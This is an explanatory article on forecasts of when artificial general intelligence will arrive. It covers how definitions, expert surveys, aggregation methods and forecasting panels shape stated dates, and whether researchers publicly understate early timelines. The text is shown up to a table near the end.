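# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and why stated dates can differ from private beliefs

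## What an AGI forecast says, and what it leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when such AI will arrive. Researchers' estimates run from the next year or two to the next century, and funders, governments and people choosing careers plan around them. Some people suspect that some researchers who privately expected AGI early kept quiet or gave later dates in public, because they feared speeding up a race to build AGI first, in which each developer is tempted to spend less on safety. Judging that suspicion requires care about what a forecast is, because the same person can honestly give two forecasts that are decades apart.

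### Which event?

People use "AGI" to mean several different events. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", a definition Ajeya Cotra quotes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity. A system might do most paid work and still fail that test. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition that 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises as too strict, because it requires robotic skill, and also too loose, because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

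In September 2026 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. A month later Hassabis put AGI two to three years off. It is hard to tell whether the three disagree about what AI can do or only about what "AGI" means.

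Forecasters who want to make specific claims therefore use narrower milestones. The least demanding of the common ones is the automated coder, a term from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. The group now says that an AI company has an automated coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This test compares losing all the engineers with losing the AI, so the engineers may still be better at many tasks. Cotra calls this kind of threshold parity. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she adds a lower threshold, adequacy, where AI could keep a sector running, though poorly, without any people, and a higher one, supremacy, where removing the people would raise output.

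The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly replaces the term "AGI" with a description: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The working test is whether such a system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from the largest surveys of AI researchers, is a still more demanding standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The tasks include plumbing and surgery, and a machine that can do them but costs more than a person doesn't qualify. The definition exempts only tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The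 same survey defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, achieving HLMI would also achieve FAOL, yet respondents expect FAOL much later.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so it has no fixed place in this order. It could arrive before AGI if narrower systems automate enough research, or after AGI if AGI spreads slowly.

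A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Turning time horizons into a date for the automated coder requires guessing how long a horizon is long enough and how the trend will speed up or slow down. The second guess alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

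One person's dates for two of these milestones can differ widely, partly because a date for "every task" is the date when AI can do the last one, which is usually expected to be physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate an even more demanding milestone, AI that could maintain itself and keep multiplying if every human died. By Cotra's account of an earlier exchange, Lee would not be surprised if the necessary cognitive abilities existed within ten years. His median for the whole milestone is fifty years. The gap is mostly the time needed to develop robots with hands that can feel and motors that do not wear out in a week, and to build factories that can make them by the million.

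Definitions also matter for forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. Cotra thinks that if someone's median estimate is a few years away, a different definition of powerful AI can double or triple that time.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is odder. The survey's combined forecasts put them about seventy years apart, though AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that the two questions went to different participants, so no one respondent necessarily believes both dates. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but one possibility they suggest is that people asked about occupations may have pictured machines actually taking the jobs, although the question told them to consider only whether machines could do the work.

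### Feasible, built, in wide use

In the survey's questions about individual tasks, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year, should it choose to. A forecast of feasibility can therefore come true even if no lab implements the task.

Even if a system is technically possible, it will be built only if somebody pays for it and nobody stops them. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not made clear whether its dates were for what would happen or for what was technically possible, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming the latter while its documentation implied the former. Its dates now assume that work proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who accepts such a date but expects governments to slow development should give a later date for when the system will actually be built.

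Wide use comes later still, and forecasters disagree about how much later. Lee visited a firm whose delivery robots already seemed to work well, and wrote that they were about to be everywhere. Six years on, the firm is far bigger, but the robots are still not everywhere. He would allow ten to twenty years between the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities and a hundred million affordable ones. Cotra expects a much shorter lag inside the AI industry, no more than a couple of years after the capability exists, because AI companies already automate their own work as aggressively as they can. Both could be right, since Lee's examples are physical robots and Cotra is describing an industry that adopts software quickly.

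### The spread behind the date

Once a forecaster has defined the event, their timeline should give a probability for each year in which it might happen. The median is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which they give it a 10% and a 90% chance. The mode is the most likely year.

The dates that summarize a forecast can be far apart. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and has a reputation for early dates. Its most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of AGI by then. His median is 2030. His 10th percentile is 2027 and his 90th is after 2050, leaving a 20% chance of an outcome outside that range. Ord's own median, for transformative AI, is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

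The long right-hand tail is typical, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. Lee gives self-sufficient AI a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. If that chance is above 10%, his forecast has no 90th percentile, because there is no year by which he would be 90% sure it had arrived. The possibility that it never arrives also makes an average date meaningless, but the forecast still has a median.

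Medians can also exaggerate disagreement. Take two forecasters, Ada and Ben, writing at the end of 2026. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 9% |
| 2029 | 18% | 15% |
| 2033 | 50% | 31% |
| 2035 | 59% | 37% |
| 2040 | 72% | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% | 75% |

Ada's median forecast for AGI is 2033 and Ben's is 2040. Although their medians are seven years apart, their probabilities that AGI arrives in the next three years differ by only three percentage points, so they ought to agree on any decision that depends on those years. They mainly disagree about 2030 to 2033, when Ada thinks AGI has a 32% chance of arriving and Ben thinks it has a 16% chance.

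The next three years will not do much to settle whose forecast is better, either. Ada gave an 82% chance that 2029 would end without AGI, and Ben gave 85%. If it does, an onlooker who had trusted them equally should then favour Ben by about 51 to 49. If 2033 also ends without AGI, the odds are still only about 58 to 42. By the end of 2029, Ada's median will have moved even if she has learned nothing else. She had put 18% on AGI arriving by then. Once that is ruled out, half of her remaining probability lies before the end of 2035, so her median is two years later than it was. A later date therefore does not necessarily mean that a forecaster has changed their mind or that the first date was insincere.

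### What "short" used to mean

People in the field describe one another as having short or long timelines, but the meaning of these terms has changed. Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, recalls that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, short timelines meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. The opposing camp saw no evidence that it would arrive in, say, the next 30. Claiming short timelines required a lengthy defense. Toner cites a 2016 post that takes 8,500 words to argue for a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

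Ord's example of very short timelines is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. His example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. A forecast of twenty years would once have counted as short. By November 2026 the early end of the range had moved again. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports experts who say that superintelligence, AI well beyond the best humans, may come as soon as the following year.

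It is less certain how far the change extends outside the field. A commenter on Toner's post objected that long timelines had become short only in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. A researcher who privately admitted to "short timelines" in 2016 may have meant 2030 or 2035, so the phrase is not evidence that they secretly believed AGI was two or three years away.

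### Belief, statement and reasons

What a person believes about AGI, what they say about it in public, and the reasons they give may not match, even when nobody is hiding anything.

Many people have no settled belief to report. One forecaster, commenting on LessWrong under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), first placed himself between two colleagues. He withdrew that description after looking harder at his own numbers, and admitted that his views were not very stable on reflection. Others publish two dates. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published his model's median date for the automated coder, late 2030, alongside his overall view of mid-2032. He had added time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. It would therefore be wrong to quote late 2030 as Lifland's belief, even though he published that date.

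News coverage can lose the distinction between a forecast's single most likely year (its mode) and its median. *AI 2027* was named after the year its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive. When they released it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later reported that the group had pushed back its prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that these reports compared the old mode with a new median, and attributed to Kokotajlo a model run that used Lifland's settings. The dates had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied.

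A forecaster's reasons for holding a belief can differ from their reasons for voicing it. Hassabis, who now gives 2028 or 2029 as his date for AGI, has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. This gives him a motive for speaking urgently, but it doesn't establish whether he believes the date, and it isn't an admission that he adjusted the date.

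A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 can withhold that belief by publishing nothing, or misstate it by writing 2050. The researcher can also publish the date but withhold some of the evidence behind it. Kokotajlo did this openly in December 2025, when he wrote that private information led him towards somewhat earlier dates but did not say what the information was.

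## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who don't share their forecasts publicly may still give them in an anonymous survey. The best-known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She has kept the questions almost the same and has published the first three sets of results. Someone who fears encouraging a race to AGI has little reason to answer dishonestly, since readers see no names and one reply among hundreds barely changes the published date.

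### Who answered

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues sought out people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR). They had working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The 2022 survey went only to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 (17%) replied.

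The survey's 15% response rate is ordinary for its size. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis by Hamilton in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect a response rate of about 10%, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that got 4%. It matters more whether the people who did not respond would have answered differently. The organisers described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that strong views about AI risk would not affect who took part. AI Impacts also offered a $50 reward to one random group of about a thousand people and no reward to another, then extended the offer to everyone after the first group responded at a higher rate.

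Grace and colleagues then looked up public details of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The survey could therefore have missed some early dates, because company staff see new systems before anyone else does. But most of the characteristics the team checked, including citations and years in the field, had no significant link to people's answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents with a first degree from Asia did differ significantly, expecting HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Researchers with such degrees were also somewhat less likely to respond, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

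Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, and the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked for "current best guesses". The results therefore show what a broad group of published researchers guess when asked. They are much weaker evidence of what the few people who think about AGI dates professionally believe, and those are the people others suspect of hiding their estimates.

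### Two ways to ask for a date

Each respondent gave three points on a personal probability curve for the arrival of HLMI. Half estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the question. The group given probabilities and asked to fill in years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040. The group given fixed periods and asked to fill in probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Fixed periods also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held much the same beliefs, and someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both forms. Many respondents must therefore have worked out an answer on the spot, using the numbers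 in the question as a guide.

Pooling both groups gives the survey's headline result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Secondary accounts often give the year as 2040, which is the result for only one of the two forms. That year is also close to the 2040–2050 median in an older poll, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The poll dates from 2012 and 2013, but the paper went online again as a preprint in August 2025, so it is easy to mistake for new work.

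The three published surveys compare as follows. FAOL is full automation of labour, the version of the question that asks about occupations.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| People answering on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
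| People answering on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 survey and the next one, during which ChatGPT was released. The later survey also invited authors from four more venues, but this does not explain the larger shift, because those authors gave almost exactly the same HLMI date as authors from the original two.

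Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. On average, the date for a task moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 dates moved later. Between 2016 and 2023, 15 of 18 task forecasts moved later, even though the forecast for all tasks together moved earlier. Researchers seem to base their dates for HLMI on a general impression of how fast the field is moving, which ChatGPT changed, rather than add up their forecasts for individual tasks.

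### Every task or every job

The 2023 median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, so one unusual sample cannot explain it.

Besides the definitions, Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before dating FAOL, respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. They most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), the category closest to their own. Thinking about the hardest job to automate is likely to make people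 give a later date for all jobs.

The preparation cannot be the whole cause, because the later dates appear before the final question. The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance of automating surgeons, and of automating AI researchers, at dates after 2047, even though HLMI by definition covers everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. Asking about even one job seems to produce a later date than asking about tasks. Perhaps people think a job involves responsibility and trust as well as tasks.

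The survey also produced a third, rougher estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need fifteen more at a constant pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, which gives the earlier date some support. But each projection covers a single area, such as speech recognition, rather than every task. Most respondents also thought that progress had sped up during their careers, so assuming a constant pace probably underestimates future progress.

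Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the common mistake of describing FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If FAOL did require deployment, that would explain a long delay.

A change of wording that should hardly matter thus shifts the forecast date about five times as much as it shifted between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released. The surveys cannot date AGI's arrival to within a few decades. They are better evidence of how forecasts change, because Grace asked similar people the same questions each time, and whatever makes the FAOL answers late presumably did so in both 2022 and 2023.

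### How far apart the respondents are

A single median date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from the 2023 survey. In the table, 15% of respondents answered at or below the "low" figure, and 15% answered at or above the "high" figure.

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
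| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

In October 2023, about one in seven of the respondents who filled in years, or roughly 130 people, gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. About as many put the even-odds date at 2073 or later. Very early dates were a minority view among published researchers but not a rare one, and people were willing to write them down on an anonymous form.

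The table also shows how the form of the question affected answers at a single point in time. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years in one group and a 30% chance in the other.

Graphs of the survey can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. In the best-known graph, the narrow band around the average curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average. The band became narrower in 2023 because more people took part. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

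Respondents may not realise how divided they are, perhaps because they rarely compare dates. Of the 671 who were asked in the 2023 survey how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

### From three answers to one curve

To get a date such as 2047 from thousands of replies, the analysts first turn each person's three points into a curve that gives a probability for every year, then combine the curves.

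For the first step, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves defined by two numbers. Such a curve can be made to pass through two points but usually not three, so they used the curve that came closest overall. Sometimes that curve comes close to two points and misses the third by a wide margin. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance that the event would take longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. He informally estimates that more than 15% of the curves fit very badly. When he replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

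The second step matters much more. The published method takes the average probability for each year. If *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the chance that person *i* gives to HLMI by year *t*, and *n* people answered, the combined forecast is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + … + *F*<sub>n</sub>(*t*)] / *n*

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. No particular researcher need hold that date.

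Adamczewski uses the median probability for each year instead. In an invented example, five people give HLMI by 2040 chances of 0%, 2%, 10%, 70% and 98%, for an average of 36% and a median of 10%. For 2080 they give 5%, 60%, 90%, 100% and 100%, for an average of 71% and a median of 90%. A few confident people pull the average up in the early years, and a few doubters hold it down in the later years. Neither group shifts the median this way, so its curve starts lower, climbs more steeply and ends higher. The real answers show the same pattern, most strongly for FAOL, which one large group of respondents gives almost no chance in the last decades of this century and another considers nearly certain.

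Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't give a useful forecast, because the analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years. A handful of such answers raise the average wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) to about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski's other large change is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers, with equal weight on each. His figures show how much depends on these choices:

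| Answers used | Combined by | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun puts the FAOL median at 2110, compared with 2116 in the published paper.) The last row both pools the answers and uses the median instead of the average. Pooling accounts for the shift in the middle date from 2047 to 2073, since the choice between average and median makes little difference there. Using the median shortens the tail, so the 80% date is earlier than in either of the other rows, even though half the weight is on FAOL.

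He pools the results because he thinks readers will remember only one number, and two separate results let them choose the one they like. He looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. Most readers therefore see only the earlier of researchers' two very different answers, even though no one has concealed anything.

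The case against pooling is that it can produce a date neither group believes, because if respondents took the two questions to mean different things, 2073 combines answers about different events. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool two forms of the HLMI question whose answers differ by a factor of two. That is a fair point about consistency, but it could equally be a reason to pool less. He has only moderate confidence in pooling and very low confidence that the median is better than the average, so 2073 is best treated as an alternative to 2047, not as a better estimate of what researchers think. It is easier to accept his advice to quote a range, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and to show how much respondents disagree. In his pooled figures, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

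### Answers from before reasoning models

Respondents to the 2023 survey answered in October, before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and before AI agents could carry out long computer tasks on their own. Some of their forecasts soon looked out of date. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Nine months after the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Competition problems are far easier than open ones, but the result suggested that AI was not lagging in mathematics as much as respondents had expected.

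In October 2025 AI Impacts described the results of a newer survey, from 2024, as "coming soon", but they had not appeared by June 2026, when a reader was still asking for them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, still treats 2047 as the latest figure from a large expert survey. That figure reflects researchers' opinions in October 2023, which may have changed since, given that the median forecast moved by 13 years in little over a year.

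### Doubts about scaling

A more recent survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) seems to point towards later dates. It was part of a study of the future of AI research that lasted from summer 2024 to spring 2025. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of the 475 respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students. The survey asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

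The result is certainly a vote against one route to AGI, and Landymore, writing in Futurism, presented it as a resounding rebuff to the technology industry. But the question did not ask for a date. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more breakthrough, and expects that breakthrough by 2030, should answer "unlikely", as should a researcher who expects no AGI this century.

The phrase "current AI approaches" is vague as well. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, although the question covered every existing method. During the study, companies were beginning to train language models to reason by trial and error. Respondents could have counted this as either more scaling or a new approach. The 76% figure is therefore compatible with almost any median date, including the early dates people gave in 2023.

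### People who work on AI safety

The people most worried about a race to build AGI have the clearest motive for hiding an early date. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for their estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the results ("x-risk" is short for *existential risk*, the field's term for such threats). The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. As in the expert survey, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

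Among the 59 respondents, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half gave a year between 2031 and 2036. The earliest answer was 2027. The latest was 2045, which is two years before the expert survey's median for HLMI. Forty-eight respondents also gave a year for a 25% chance, with a median of 2030. The definition includes manual work, and several respondents had chosen later dates to allow for robots. One respondent's date would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

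These answers were close partly because of who was invited. One commenter, Jan, objected that the guests came largely from a single cluster of opinion, which he put at perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety, and that some had read memos by its central figures before taking the survey. One of the organisers accepted the description of the guests but doubted that the memos had much influence. Another commenter said any such meeting would have a selection effect, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety.

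Commenters also disagreed about why the answers span a much narrower range of years than those in the 2023 expert survey. One attributed this to the definition, because "more than 90% of roles" excludes the last and hardest jobs, which people can imagine taking a century to automate. Another thought the difference was mostly due to who was surveyed. Both explanations are plausible. The expert survey shows how much wording alone can change a forecast date, and most of its respondents had given little thought to when AGI would arrive. The surveys were also more than two years apart, so nobody can say how much of the fourteen-year difference between 2047 and 2033 comes from the definition, the respondents or the news in between.

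Unlike the expert survey, the safety survey includes only people who agreed to let the organisers share their answers publicly. Most of these 59 respondents put AGI within ten years, so caution about a race had not kept everyone quiet. But anyone at the summit who wanted to keep a date private could decline and would then be missing from the results, which limits what the survey can show about concealment.

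## Forecasting panels and open forecasting sites

Respondents to the 2023 expert survey typically spent about 15 minutes on it, and nobody will ever check how accurate any individual's forecasts were. By contrast, the organisers of forecasting panels and sites define in advance what would count as the event, ask people the same question again as the news changes, and keep each person's answers so that they can score them.

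Some people suspect that researchers misstate their AGI dates. A good scoring rule discourages this, because forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance but says 10%, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. If they say 30%, it is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which is the best they can expect from any answer. But forecasts are scored only when the question resolves, so someone who hid an early AGI date would not be penalised until AGI arrived, when a place on a leaderboard would hardly matter. In practice, organisers can score people only on short-range questions and hope that those who do well on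 them are also good at long-range ones.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports 339 experts, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists another 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry, a broader group than the published AI researchers in Grace's surveys. Most of the superforecasters earned the title in an earlier geopolitical forecasting tournament, and the rest through their accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. In the first three rounds, participants wrote out their reasons and took a median of 44 minutes per survey, nearly three times as long as respondents took in 2023.

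The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

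The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute's post does not give an AGI year for the public.

The year 2050 is the median only for cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the experts' unconditional median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. The 2023 survey's 2047 is an unconditional date, so it isn't directly comparable with 2050.

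The later date is surprising, because LEAP's AGI is in some ways easier to build than high-level machine intelligence. It needs no robots, and it can cost more than a person. The date may be later partly because the question is about when the panel will judge that AGI has arrived. A member who expects AGI in 2035, but also expects economists to dispute it for several years, should give a date nearer 2040. The panel's broader membership may also contribute, since economists and policy researchers could well expect slower change than people who build AI.

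In LEAP's first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel's members would then choose each description as the best match. It first reported the answers as though they were probabilities, and revised its report after critics objected. Someone who is sure that half the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 50%, and so should someone who thinks it equally likely that everyone or no one will choose it, but only the second person thinks that rapid progress has a 50% chance. The AGI question in the eighth round avoids this error by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

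*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post by one of the critics, also objects to the descriptions themselves, arguing that even the "slow" one described something close to AGI by 2030. The complaint seems fair, because panel members who expected much less had no suitable option to choose, and the answers could make the panel look more confident of fast progress than it was.

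A major advantage of a panel is that the same people can answer the same question twice. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth round, members rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New recruits can't explain these changes, but the changes are small, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

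### Forecasts that have already come due

None of this shows whether the panel predicts AI well. Its AGI dates can't be checked for a long time, but some of its other forecasts can be checked sooner. In the eighth round, members predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach on METR's mostly software tasks by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

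On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was less than half an hour short of the other two groups' medians.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. That figure is for 50% success, so it does not directly settle a forecast about 80% success. METR also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon had grown at that rate from its May value, it would have passed eight hours in early October and would now be close to twelve. The panel had also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster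 gave it even odds by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

Time horizons measure a narrower range of skills than AGI would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do everything a person can do in two hours, because nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A panel member could therefore be badly wrong about the horizon and still make a sensible forecast of when AI will be able to replace lawyers and managers.

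Still, the error extended beyond one benchmark. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared LEAP forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October. He had joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but models reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

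Todd took part in the contest he is scoring, and in 2025 he had argued publicly for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But his own two clear misses also underestimated the pace of progress, which does not flatter him. He also found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. They underestimated what the systems could do, and what customers would pay for them, much more than they underestimated the disruption to the wider economy.

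Researchers answering anonymously had made the same mistake about mathematics. Todd cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose results the group posted in September 2026. The median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

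### The 2022 tournament

The same institute had seen forecasters underestimate AI before. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams. The tournament rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

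By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what AI then did:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
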